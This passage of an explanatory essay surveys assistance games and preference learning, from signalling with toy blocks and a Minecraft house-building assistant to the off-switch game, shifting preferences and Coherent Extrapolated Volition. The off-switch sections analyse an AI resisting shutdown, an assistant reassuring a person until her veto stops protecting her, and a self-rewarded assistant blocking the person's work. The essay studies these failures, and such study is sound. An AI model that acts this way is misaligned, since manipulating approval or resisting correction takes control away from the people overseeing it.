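A lesson helps only if the robot interprets it as a lesson. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) works through a case where the person has no way to get what she wants if the robot misses the signal.

Two toy blocks already stand one on top of the other, and the person and the robot will add one each. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top. If she wants A, she has to start at the side. If she wants B, she can start with either, so a robot that takes her to be acting as if alone expects her to start at the side half the time. Let b be its prior probability for A. After a block at the side, that becomes

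$$P(A \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

With b at 0.2, the result is only one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If she had started on top, the robot would have added a block at the side and still completed B. Whenever b is below one third, she cannot get A, however rational the robot assumes she is.

Now suppose she chooses her block to inform the robot, and the robot knows this. Someone who wants B does better to start with the top block, because shape A has no block there and a robot that interprets her literally and occasionally errs is then less likely to go wrong. The robot can therefore infer A from a block at the side. In the limit of a perfectly rational person, it becomes certain of this after one block, whatever its prior. Researchers call her behaviour pedagogic and the robot's interpretation pragmatic. Lazarski and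 Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies if every goal has its own signal and the person can signal without any loss. Finding the policies then takes about as long as planning with a known goal.

They tested the method only in simulation on this example, and it depends on the person knowing the convention. With b = 0.2 again, the literal robot builds the wrong shape 20% of the time, whenever she wants A. The pragmatic robot is never wrong with a person who signals. But if she starts with either block at random when she wants B, the robot infers A in half of those cases and is wrong 40% of the time overall. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to worries of this kind that the pragmatic robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control. That is an advantage for someone who has learned how it responds, but it may confidently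 build the wrong thing for a first-time user.

The 2016 model avoids this difficulty by assuming that both players can agree on what each signal means before the person sees θ. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) shows that the players can learn to coordinate over repeated rounds, even if θ changes between rounds, as long as the sequence is fixed beforehand. The players' average reward approaches at least 63% of what the best joint policy would have earned, but this guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too.

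### AssistanceZero and real builders

Real people don't follow such an algorithm, so an assistant for them needs a model of how they actually behave. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one for a game in which an assistant helps someone build a house in Minecraft, a video game about placing blocks. The house is θ, which only the person can see. Each correct block placed or removed earns both of them +1, and each wrong one −1. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

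A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. A search adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero then uses those predictions to pick the assistant's action.

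Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a simulated person that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions by five people. Simulated people that acted rationally, or nearly so, predicted real players' actions poorly and built much faster than the players did. In tests with the more realistic simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the number of actions the person took from 245 to 179. Another assistant, trained to imitate a human helper in the way developers fine-tune chatbots on example answers, built 3% of the house, and the person took 241 actions.

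They then tested AssistanceZero with 16 participants. Each built a house once for practice and then four more times: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. Participants rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

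The study by Laidlaw and colleagues is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work outside toy problems, though it did not compare its assistant with one trained with full RLHF. The study also gave participants their θ, a house shown as a translucent blueprint over the game. They never had to decide what they wanted, and the blueprint stayed the same until they had finished. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues only outline a method. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had done it. An assistant that fooled the user would still score badly, and one that asked a clarifying question could score better.

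The shared reward matters for safety. While trying to get the standard algorithm to work, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant could then gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

### The off-switch game

A shared reward can also give an AI a reason to let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses an AI that is considering one action but doesn't know what it is worth to the person. The AI can act without asking, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the action and waiting for the person to approve or veto it.

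Suppose the action is worth +2 or −1 to her, with equal probability, and switching off is worth 0.

| What happens | If the action is worth +2 | If it is worth −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI acts without asking | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| The AI switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The AI defers, and she vetoes the bad case | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The AI defers, and she approves everything | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |

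If she vetoes only the bad case, deferring is worth 1, twice as much as acting. The AI has no reason to disable its off switch, because she would use it only when that is better by the AI's own objective. In general, write U for the value of the action and π<sup>H</sup>(U) for the probability that she approves an action worth U. The AI's incentive to defer is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi^H(U)\,U\right] - \max\left\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\right\},$$

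which is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in the example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if she always decides correctly, and that it is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The AI's incentive to defer shrinks as it grows more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is worth +2, deferring yields 1.98 on average and acting yields 1.97. The game has no penalty for waiting, but a penalty above 0.01 would make acting the better choice.

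The advantage of deferring also shrinks when the person makes mistakes. In the original even-odds example, a noisily rational person with β = 1 approves the good action 88% of the time and the bad one 27% of the time, so deferring is worth about 0.75, which is still more than acting without asking. At β = 0.1 the figures are 55% and 48%, deferring is worth about 0.31, and the AI does better to act without asking. The two options are equal at a β of about 0.42. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think an AI should sometimes override a person for this reason. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds, for several models of limited rationality, that the AI will keep deferring to an imperfect person only if it remains uncertain.

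The last row of the table shows a different kind of failure. Suppose the assistant spent the previous week reassuring the person so thoroughly that she now approves whatever it proposes. Her θ has not changed, and the bad action is still worth −1 by her own standards. The assistant still announces its plan, and the switch still works. But deferring is now worth 0.5, the same as acting without asking, so her veto no longer protects her. If she approves bad actions with probability q and always approves good ones, deferring is worth 1 − q/2, so the protection shrinks steadily as q rises.

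Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show mathematically that if her answer doesn't depend on the action's value, it is no more informative than a random event such as lightning striking the robot. Deferring is then never better than the better of acting and switching off. An AI that foresees the effect of its reassurance would avoid reassuring her in this game, because doing so lowers the value of deferring from 1 to 0.5, although other objectives can give an AI reason to alter her judgement. An AI that doesn't notice the effect is in a worse position, because it takes her approval as proof that the action is worth +2 when the odds are still even.

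### What the argument for deference needs

The argument rests on several premises:

- The AI's objective is the person's reward. If it scored by something else, such as the number of tasks it finished, a veto would only be an obstacle.
- The AI is uncertain, and its prior includes the truth. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Carey showing that an AI with a wrong prior about someone's values or rationality can resist correction even within an assistance game.
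- The person knows what she is approving, and the AI has no decisive information that she lacks. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a result by Garber and colleagues in which private information can lead even an AI that shares her goals to resist shutdown.
- The AI can't get the same information another way. Otherwise, as *The Veto Variable* points out, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.
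- Her decision depends closely enough on what the action is worth to her. **This is the premise that needs a judgement the AI has not altered.**

An AI can undermine the last premise by talking to her, without touching the switch. Checking that the switch works, or that the AI always waits for an answer, would not reveal the problem. A long record of approvals wouldn't either, since a person who approves everything produces the same record as a person with an excellent assistant. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to find out whether she still rejects proposals that are bad for her.

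### One θ for the whole game

Compared with a fixed source, a partner can say what her behaviour means, answer questions and stop the AI, and the AI has reasons to listen. All three depend on her knowing something that the AI needs to find out. The model has no place for a change in what she knows. Malik and colleagues write this into the rule for how their game moves from one step to the next:

$$P(x', \theta' \mid x, \theta, a^H, a^R) = T(x, a^H, a^R, x')\;\mathbb{1}(\theta' = \theta)$$

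Here x is the visible situation, such as the ingredients prepared so far. The last factor is 1 if θ stays the same and 0 if it changes, so the person cannot change their mind, whatever either player does. In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) object that people's objectives change, and that using a fixed objective as a proxy encourages an AI to exploit the difference between the proxy and what people actually want.

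Better communication can make this problem worse. When the assistant only watched what Alice ordered, ten fast-food meals were enough to cancel what it had learned from ten healthy ones. A pragmatic assistant with a perfectly clear signal could become certain on the first day. If her preferences then drifted, it couldn't learn the new ones, because it would already have given them a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can't raise.

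## Learning from people whose preferences are unformed or moving

An assistant can notice such a change only if its model allows Alice's choices to shift over time. It can learn a lot about someone who is still discovering a fixed θ, and it can often track a θ that drifts. But if θ responds to the assistant's actions, the assistant has no general guarantee of success unless it knows something about that response.

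### A person who is still finding out what she likes

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, modelled a person in the middle of this discovery. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem about learning by trial and error. A player faces several slot-machine levers, called arms, each with its own fixed average payout, and tries to win as much as possible. In the assistive version, the arms could be dishes, and θ would say how often each one pleases Alice. Chance draws θ once, and neither Alice nor the assistant sees it. Each round then has three steps:

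1. Alice asks for a dish, based on what she has eaten so far and how much she liked it.
2. The assistant sees her request and serves a dish, which may be a different one.
3. Alice eats it and finds out how much she likes it. The assistant does not.

Alice therefore holds all the direct evidence about θ, and the assistant has only her requests. The measure of success is regret, the shortfall from always serving the best dish:

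$$\bar{R}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t})$$

Here μ\* is the average enjoyment of the best dish and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the dish served in round t.

If Alice already knows what she likes and only slips now and then, the assistant can serve whichever dish she has requested most often. Suppose she asks for the better of two dishes 80% of the time. A few early slips might put the wrong dish ahead, but the right one soon takes the lead and keeps it. Chan and colleagues prove that the total expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however many meals she orders. In this example the limit is five times the difference in value between the two dishes.

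The same rule can fail forever if she is still learning. Suppose she knows that the soup pleases her half the time, but has never had the noodles, which would please her 80% of the time. She tries the noodles first and afterwards asks for whatever has the best average so far. One time in five, the first bowl disappoints her, so her average for noodles is 0 and she asks for soup from then on. An assistant that copies her most frequent request, and breaks ties in favour of the latest one, serves soup as well. Each new request for soup makes the assistant more confident that soup is the better choice for her. Nobody tries the noodles again, and she loses an average of 0.3 per meal.

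She would have got stuck without an assistant too. To do better, the assistant has to serve dishes she has not asked for. It could bring her noodles on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and follow her most frequent request the rest of the time. The extra bowls move her average for noodles towards the true 80%, and she starts asking for them herself. Chan and colleagues prove that such a schedule makes the share of wrong dishes fall towards zero, provided that she most often requests the dish with the best average so far. The noodles change her requests but not θ, though someone who saw only the requests could easily conclude that the assistant had changed her tastes.

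In a variant of the game, the assistant moves first in each round and either picks an arm itself or lets the person pick. Chan and colleagues trained a neural network to play the assistant and found that its behaviour fell into three phases. It first explored by picking all the arms about equally often, so that the simulated person got a good estimate of each. It then let her choose and observed her choices, and finally it picked the arm it had inferred was best. A network trained to help someone who already knew her preferences skipped the first phase.

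### Poor learners can be easy to help

People who learn poorly on their own can be easier to help than good learners. One example is a person who follows a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. She asks for the same dish again if it just pleased her, and otherwise picks another at random. On her own she never settles, because even the best dish sometimes disappoints her, and she switches whenever it does. If she could choose only between soup and noodles, she would keep choosing soup, which pleases her less often, for about 29% of her meals.

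But her requests are very informative. She asks for the dish she was last served if she liked it and for a different one if she did not, so the assistant can reconstruct every reward and use a good bandit algorithm to decide what to serve, whatever she asked for. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can then do as well as an ideal learner who sees the rewards directly. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, the pair had a regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted strategy. Across a range of simulated strategies, regret with assistance was lower when a person's first five actions revealed more about the best arm (a correlation of −0.82).

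The assistant has to know how the person learns. When it correctly modelled a person using win-stay, lose-shift, it raised her total reward over the 50 rounds by 3.75. When it assumed that she knew her preferences and occasionally slipped, it lowered her reward by 1.97 compared with having no assistant. For a person who picked the best arm so far 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise, the corresponding figures were a gain of 2.13 and a loss of 3.95. For three of the five learning strategies, an observer who assumed that the person knew her preferences had a worse estimate of θ after only five actions than before seeing any.

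Chan and colleagues tested only simulated people, and they list the simplicity of the simulated strategies as a major limitation. Win-stay, lose-shift also loses much of its advantage when the assistant has to carry out each request, because each signal then uses up one of the person's meals.

An assistant that can observe a person but not intervene may learn nothing about how she ranks the options she doesn't choose. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a no-regret learner, meaning someone whose average regret per step (her shortfall from the best option) goes to zero. Predicting that her latest choice is her favourite works well, and when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the assistant's total regret exceeds hers by at most 1. But if she orders salad every day from the start, she may love salad and hate everything else, or she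 may like every dish equally, and the assistant won't know which when the salad runs out.

An observer can infer the rest of her ranking if her choices settle into the noisily rational pattern, because she still sometimes orders worse dishes, and orders the worst ones least. If β is 1 and she ends up ordering salad 73% of the time and burgers 27%, salad must be worth about 1 more to her than burgers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who infers rewards from these frequencies gets steadily closer to the truth as her early, uninformed orders become a smaller part of the record. The observer has to know β, and she has to keep making mistakes, because the choices of someone who learns to choose perfectly give less evidence about her ranking.

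### Following a change of goal

When θ itself can move, old evidence has to lose weight. The simplest way to do this is to give θ a fixed chance of changing before each choice:

$$P(\theta_t \mid c_{1:t}) \propto P(c_t \mid \theta_t) \sum_{\theta_{t-1}} P(\theta_t \mid \theta_{t-1})\, P(\theta_{t-1} \mid c_{1:t-1})$$

The sum carries the previous estimate forward and allows for a change, and the first factor updates it with the latest choice. Take the ten healthy meals followed by ten fast-food meals, again with β = 1, which left the fixed model at 50:50. Suppose the assistant now allows a 5% chance of a switch before each meal. After the ten healthy meals, it is 97% confident that Alice prefers healthy food. The first three burgers reduce this to 82%, 57% and 32%, and after the fifth it is 92% confident that she prefers fast food. But no run of healthy meals would raise its confidence much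 above 97%, and three burgers in a bad week would mislead it. A smaller chance of switching makes the estimate steadier but slower to respond.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, argue that existing filters of this kind work poorly when tasks overlap, because they rely on a short history of actions. Chopping vegetables, for instance, could be part of making a salad or a stew. Their robot cooks with a person who may switch recipes halfway through without telling it. The robot has a list of possible recipes and many of the possible orders for their steps.

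The robot keeps up to three subsets of the person's past actions, each of which could belong to one recipe, and adds each new action to every subset. If no subset fits any recipe, it infers that she has changed her mind. To find which earlier actions still count, it discards those that appear in the fewest recipes until the rest, together with her latest action, fit a single recipe.

The robot also chooses its own steps to learn more about the person's goal. Looking three steps ahead, it prefers steps that are useful for many of the recipes still possible. Neither partner can repeat a step, so the person is left with steps that fit fewer recipes, and her next step reveals more about what she is making.

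Ghose and colleagues tested this in simulation with 30 recipes, running three trials for each of the 870 combinations of a first and a second recipe. A session without mistakes averaged 28.7 steps. One simulated person never changed goal, one switched once at random, and one switched and also made a mistake on 10% of steps. With both people who switched, the robot stopped guessing wrongly sooner than one using a recursive filter, and the person and robot together wasted fewer steps. With the person who never switched, both robots settled on the right recipe about halfway through.

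The study had no outside participants. One of the researchers cooked with a physical robot as a proof of concept, starting a berry smoothie and switching to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change when the researcher put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender, while the recursive filter struggled until the final step. This shows that the method can run on a real robot, but it provides little evidence about how people change their minds. The method also needs a complete list of goals. And a new recipe doesn't always mean a new θ, since someone may switch to a parfait only because she has found some oats.

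A system may not need special training to follow a change in a person's preferences. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) tested a tutoring assistant on 500 opening messages, with the student's preference switching at a random point between the second and seventh turns. The component that chose between teaching styles had trained only on dialogues with fixed preferences, but the assistant still fitted the student's preferences better than versions restricted to one style. Satisfaction recovered at the first turn where the assistant could respond to the switch.

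### When preferences vary but are fixed in advance

These methods can work well in tests without guaranteeing anything about other kinds of change. The repeated assistance game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues has a guarantee for preferences that vary between rounds in a sequence fixed before play. This matches preference drift, because the assistant can't alter the sequence. Alice always knows her current θ, and the assistant learns after each round how well it did, unlike the assistant in the bandit game.

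The guarantee concerns assistance regret. A joint policy consists of π<sub>H</sub>, which says what Alice does for each θ, and π<sub>A</sub>, which says how the assistant responds to each of her actions. For a number α between 0 and 1, α-assistance regret is

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)}).$$

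The first term is a fraction α of what the best unchanging pair of policies would have earned on the same sequence of preferences. The second is what Alice and the assistant earned while they were still learning to understand each other. In the best pair, the code between Alice and the assistant stays the same, but the pair can still follow her changing preferences because its policies give a response for every θ.

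Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms for both players that bring regret per round towards zero when α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Total regret over T rounds can grow as fast as T<sup>3/4</sup>, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the bound on regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand which sequences of her actions stand for which of the assistant's policies, halving it takes about four times as many rounds instead of 16.

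The factor of 0.63 comes from having to serve many preferences with few signals. Suppose Alice has six moods but her app has only two buttons, and the assistant must assign a dish to each button. The curry suits moods 1, 2 and 3, the pizza suits 4, 5 and 6, and the pasta suits 2, 3, 4 and 5. The best assignment is curry and pizza, which together cover all six. A greedy method picks the pasta first because it suits the most moods, and then covers only five moods whichever dish it adds.

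With k buttons, each greedy choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best assignment. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)<sup>k</sup> of the original gap is left. This fraction is a quarter for two buttons and rises toward 1/e, about 0.37, as k grows. The greedy method therefore achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

Finding the best assignment is an instance of the maximum coverage problem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite a 1998 proof by Uriel Feige that guaranteeing more than 63% of the best possible result on every such problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. They show that an efficient learning algorithm with a better guarantee for assistance games could be used to beat 63% on maximum coverage problems too. An efficient algorithm here is one whose running time grows only polynomially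 with the number of preferences and actions. Two buttons and three dishes allow only nine assignments, so a computer could check them all, but 20 buttons and ten dishes allow 10<sup>20</sup>. The limit applies to the hardest games, and an assistant may do much better in an ordinary one.

### When preferences respond to the interaction

The guarantee no longer holds if Alice's preferences θ in each round can depend on what happened in earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that in some games, every learning algorithm then has regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

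Take three possible preferences and two signals, with a reward of 1 whenever the assistant correctly identifies the present preference. Two signals can't reliably distinguish three preferences. However the players randomise, at least one preference gets through correctly no more than half the time. Nature works out which one that is and chooses it, so the players average at most 0.5 per round. Looking back over the whole game, however, one of the three preferences must have come up in at most a third of the rounds. A fixed code for the other two would have earned at least 2/3 per round. The players therefore fall behind by at least 1/6 per round, however long they practise. For k signals and more than k preferences, the bound is

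$$R_T \ge \frac{k-1}{2(k+1)}\,T,$$

which approaches half a point per round as k grows.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Nature acts as an opponent. It knows how the players choose and always picks the preference that they handle worst.
- The players randomise independently, given a history that nature also sees. They have no secret source of shared randomness.
- Alice has fewer signals than possible preferences. With a signal for every preference, this proof would not apply.
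- The theorem compares the players with the full reward of the best unchanging pair, not with 63% of it.

The last assumption matters less than it might seem. With three preferences, the weaker target is 63% of 2/3, or about 0.42. The players might earn 0.5, so the proof doesn't rule out their reaching it. With five preferences and four signals, the best pair earns at least 4/5 per round, so the weaker target is at least about 0.506. By the same reasoning, the players permanently fall slightly short of even the weaker target.

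Real people are unlikely to behave like this opponent. If Alice slowly warms to whatever she eats, the assistant could learn to predict how it changes her preferences. The theorem shows that a general guarantee needs some assumption about how preferences respond, but it doesn't show how well an assistant could do under a realistic assumption.

Responsive preferences also make regret harder to interpret. Suppose an assistant serves Alice one meal a day, earning 1 if the meal suits her and 0 otherwise. She likes mild food at first, but after ten days of spicy meals she comes to like only spicy food. Over 30 days, always serving spicy food earns 20. Judged by the preferences she had during those 30 days, always serving mild food would have earned only 10. But if the assistant had served mild food from the start, her tastes would never have changed, and it would have earned 30.

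A fair comparison has to replay the month from the beginning and let Alice's preferences respond to the other menu. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use such a measure, called policy regret, for a learner with a fixed reward function in a changing situation. Applying it to Alice would require knowing what she would have come to like if she had been served the other menu.

### Learning, drift, influence and noise can look the same

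Suppose Alice orders salads in spring and burgers in autumn, and the assistant started recommending burgers in summer. She may have learned more about what she likes, her tastes may have drifted, or the recommendations may have influenced her. If she never had a strong preference, the switch could also be chance. Behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes even when θ is fixed, and a moving θ adds further possible explanations.

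Economists face a similar problem when they study why people keep buying the same brands. James Heckman distinguishes true state dependence, in which an experience changes how someone later behaves, from spurious state dependence, which appears when people differ in ways the data do not record. Suppose half of a restaurant's customers order a burger on 90% of days and a salad on the rest, the other half do the reverse, and these rates never change. A customer who had a burger yesterday then has an 82% chance of having one today, compared with 18% for a customer who had a salad. An analyst who pooled the customers might wrongly conclude that eating a burger makes people more likely to order another.

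*State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2010) examined purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice. Shoppers tended to repeat their last brand even after the analysis allowed for differences in taste and for temporary shifts in taste that persist from one purchase to the next. The data fitted loyalty, in which buying or using a brand changes the preference for it, but did not fit learning or the effort of searching for alternatives. Purchase records can therefore sometimes distinguish a changed preference from learning, but the conclusion depends on the accuracy of the model of shopper behavior used to analyze them.

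Noise in ratings can look like a change of preference too. In a classic psychology experiment, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate them all again. The chosen item's rating tends to go up and the rejected one's down, and for decades psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the choice also reveals a preference that was already there. Suppose two posters are really worth 6.6 and 7.4 to someone who rates both at 7. She will probably choose the better one, and her next ratings will probably be closer to the true values, so a gap appears even though her preferences haven't changed. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people whose preferences never changed and found the same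 pattern.

A control group can rate everything twice before choosing, so that the choice can't cause any difference between its ratings. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 studies (2,191 participants) whose designs avoided this artefact, and still found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). Asking Alice to choose between two similar dishes may therefore shift her preferences a little. It is unclear how long such shifts last. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes one study in which they held for 30 minutes and another in which they had disappeared after 90 minutes.

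Response times give some information about noise. In a common model of decision-making, people accumulate evidence for each option until one side reaches a threshold, so a strong preference tends to produce a quick choice. *Time will tell* (2018) shows that if the noise is symmetric, response times can reveal preferences even between options the person has never chosen between. But *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that in some difficult tasks people's errors are faster than their correct answers, so the signal is imperfect. Another check is to give Alice longer to decide. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) models people who make fewer errors the longer they deliberate, so if she goes back to salad when nobody hurries her, the burger was probably a mistake.

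To separate the other explanations, an experiment has to vary both what the assistant does and what people already know. It could recruit people who usually order salad and have never tried a restaurant's burgers. A random half would eat several of the burgers before the trial starts. Independently, a random half of all participants would receive burger suggestions that contain no new facts. The table gives invented figures for the share of each group whose stated preference changes from salad to burgers over the next three months.

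| | Had not tried the burgers | Had tried the burgers |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 20% | 10% |
| Suggestions | 50% | 25% |

Asking everyone the same question twice within an hour measures the noise. If 4% appear to switch in that test, then noise accounts for about 4 of the 10% who switched without suggestions after trying the burgers, and drift for the other 6. Newcomers who received no suggestions switched 10 points more often than that group, which suggests learning. Suggestions added 15 points among people who already knew the burgers, and this difference suggests influence. They added 30 points among newcomers, so about 15 of those points come from people who tried the burgers because of the suggestions and liked them. These subtractions assume that the effects add up, and that people who still prefer salad after the tasting resemble the rest. Testing everyone again some weeks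 after the suggestions stop would show whether the influence lasts.

The trial gives only averages, so the cause of Alice's own switch could still belong to any of the four groups. The trial also can't fully separate discovering a taste from acquiring one, because eating the burgers might have created the liking that it seemed to reveal. A month without burgers might help, since an acquired taste could fade while a discovery should stay in memory. But a discovered taste could also fade if people forget what they have learned, and some theorists argue that every change of preference can be described as learning.

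An assistant that makes suggestions to everyone produces data only for the bottom row of the table, and that data usually doesn't include a record of what each user had tried. To fill in the top row, its developers would have to withhold suggestions from some users at random.

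## Whether a changing preference can be rewritten as a fixed one

A defender of the fixed model can object that such a trial never shows a preference changing at all. When Alice moves from salad to burgers, something about her or her surroundings is different, but perhaps she had one underlying preference all along and it responded to the difference. Someone who reaches for an umbrella only when it rains has not acquired a new taste for umbrellas. The defence has three steps:

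1. A designer can record whatever is different about Alice when θ changes as part of the state of the world, alongside the menu and the time of day.
2. A single reward function can then score every meal in every such state, and that function never changes.
3. A method that assumes fixed preferences therefore loses nothing.

Alice's changing preference over meals can be rewritten as a fixed one by making θ part of the state. Her reward formula, θ × health + (1 − θ) × pleasure, then covers both sets of preferences and doesn't depend on the date. It gives a salad 7.8 when θ is 0.8 and a burger 7.6 when θ is 0.2.

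### Stable tastes and a stock of experience

The best-known version of this defence comes from economics. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) propose that tastes stay the same over time and barely differ between people. On this view, an economist who sees behaviour change should look for a change in incomes or prices, including costs beyond the market price.

Their main example is music. Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker describe a listener who wants two things, music appreciation (M) and everything else (Z):

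$$U = U(M, Z), \qquad M_j = M(t_j, S_j), \qquad S_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \dots, E_j)$$

Here $t_j$ is the time she spends on music in period j, and $S_j$ is her "music capital", the skill she has built up from past listening and from her education, $E_j$. Her utility function U stays the same for life. What changes is the cost of appreciation. If an hour of her time is worth $20 and gives her one unit of appreciation as a beginner, a unit costs $20. Once practice has made her hours four times as productive, it costs $5, so she consumes more. (Stigler and Becker also subtract the value of the time that today's listening will save her later.)

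The model makes predictions that the explanation "her taste changed" does not. Suppose the amount of appreciation she consumes varies with its price to the power −ε, where ε measures how strongly she responds to price. When the price falls to a quarter, she consumes 4<sup>ε</sup> times as much appreciation and needs 4<sup>ε−1</sup> times as many hours to produce it. Her listening time therefore doubles if ε = 1.5 but halves if ε = 0.5, even though in the second case she consumes twice as much appreciation as before.

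Heroin works the other way, because using it erodes the user's capacity for euphoria and so raises the cost of each unit of euphoria. If that cost quadruples and ε is 0.5, the user takes twice as much heroin for half the euphoria. Stigler and Becker conclude that people become addicted to heroin because their demand for euphoria responds weakly to price, whereas most people assume that the addiction causes the weak response.

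Evidence on music listening is consistent with the theory, but also with other explanations. *Demand*, a survey of research on cultural consumption, describes Italian data in which people who take part in musical activities listen to all kinds of music, while non-musicians mostly listen to popular music. Practice may have built up the musicians' capital, their tastes may have changed, or they may have taken up an instrument because they already loved music.

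Gene Callahan, in an opinion piece for the Mises Institute (2001), complains that Stigler and Becker rule out changes in taste by definition. This would probably not trouble them, since they say that their hypothesis allows no direct proof, call it "trivial" in one sense, and ask readers to judge it by how useful its predictions are. That standard is sensible for explaining what people buy but less suitable for deciding what a machine should bring about, as their treatment of advertising shows.

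On their account, advertising leaves a buyer's tastes unchanged but alters how much of what she wants a product seems to provide. If a campaign convinces her that a necklace brings twice as much prestige as she had thought, the price of a unit of prestige halves for her, whether or not the claim is true. The assistant that soothed Alice's worries about her health fits the same model, since it made contentment easier to obtain. One can use the model to describe everything the assistant did without recording any change in Alice's preferences or distinguishing the soothing from an accurate lesson in nutrition.

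### What she would want if she knew more

Another way to keep a preference fixed is to define it as what a person would ask for under better conditions, rather than what she actually asks for. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is really in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. His volition stays the same if he looks inside the boxes and changes his request.

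Yudkowsky extends this idea from one fact to the whole person, and then to all of humankind. He proposes that a superintelligent AI should aim at what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. The AI would act on these extrapolated wishes where they agree.

This works well when Alice wrongly believes that the burger's new recipe is healthy. Yudkowsky would call her true preference for salad a short-distance extrapolation, which she would readily accept if somebody explained it. It is harder when the result of the extrapolation is unpredictable, which he calls "spread", or when it contradicts itself, which he calls "muddle", as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not. Alice could be muddled about her diet, resenting the assistant when it enforces the rule and reproaching it when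 it gives in.

He responds to these problems with caution. It should be easier to veto something on the basis of extrapolated wishes than to demand it, and an early AI that finds too much spread and muddle in those wishes should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing. He would give ordinary people much less room to act on each other's extrapolated wishes. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his answer.

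Yudkowsky points out that a person's volition can't be read directly, so someone has to specify a procedure for extrapolating it. Carroll and colleagues see two ways to reach a person's "true" reward function, and doubt both. One is to model her biases well enough to infer her true preference from her flawed choices, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone is consistent with any reward function. The other is to put her in a condition where she would judge correctly, but they point out that philosophers who have described such a judge set impossible requirements. Roderick Firth's ideal observer, for example, is omniscient.

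The preference a person would reach may also depend on the order of her experiences. Suppose Alice would settle on a strict diet if she studied the medical evidence first and then spent a month with friends who love food, and on a relaxed one if she did these things in the opposite order. She would be equally well informed either way, so "what she would want if she knew more" would describe two preferences. Yudkowsky's procedure would treat this as spread and leave her options open until she decides. That seems right, but it means that the AI has no fixed target for her diet until then.

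### Whose verdict goes into the function

The one-line formula has a similar gap. Suppose the assistant's soothing has moved Alice's θ from 0.8 to 0.2 and she is happily eating a burger. The formula gives this meal 7.6, her current score. Before the soothing, Alice would have given it 3.4, even if she had known that she would one day enjoy it. If the state also records her earlier θ, a function that gives the meal 3.4, or the average of 5.5, is just as fixed as the original.

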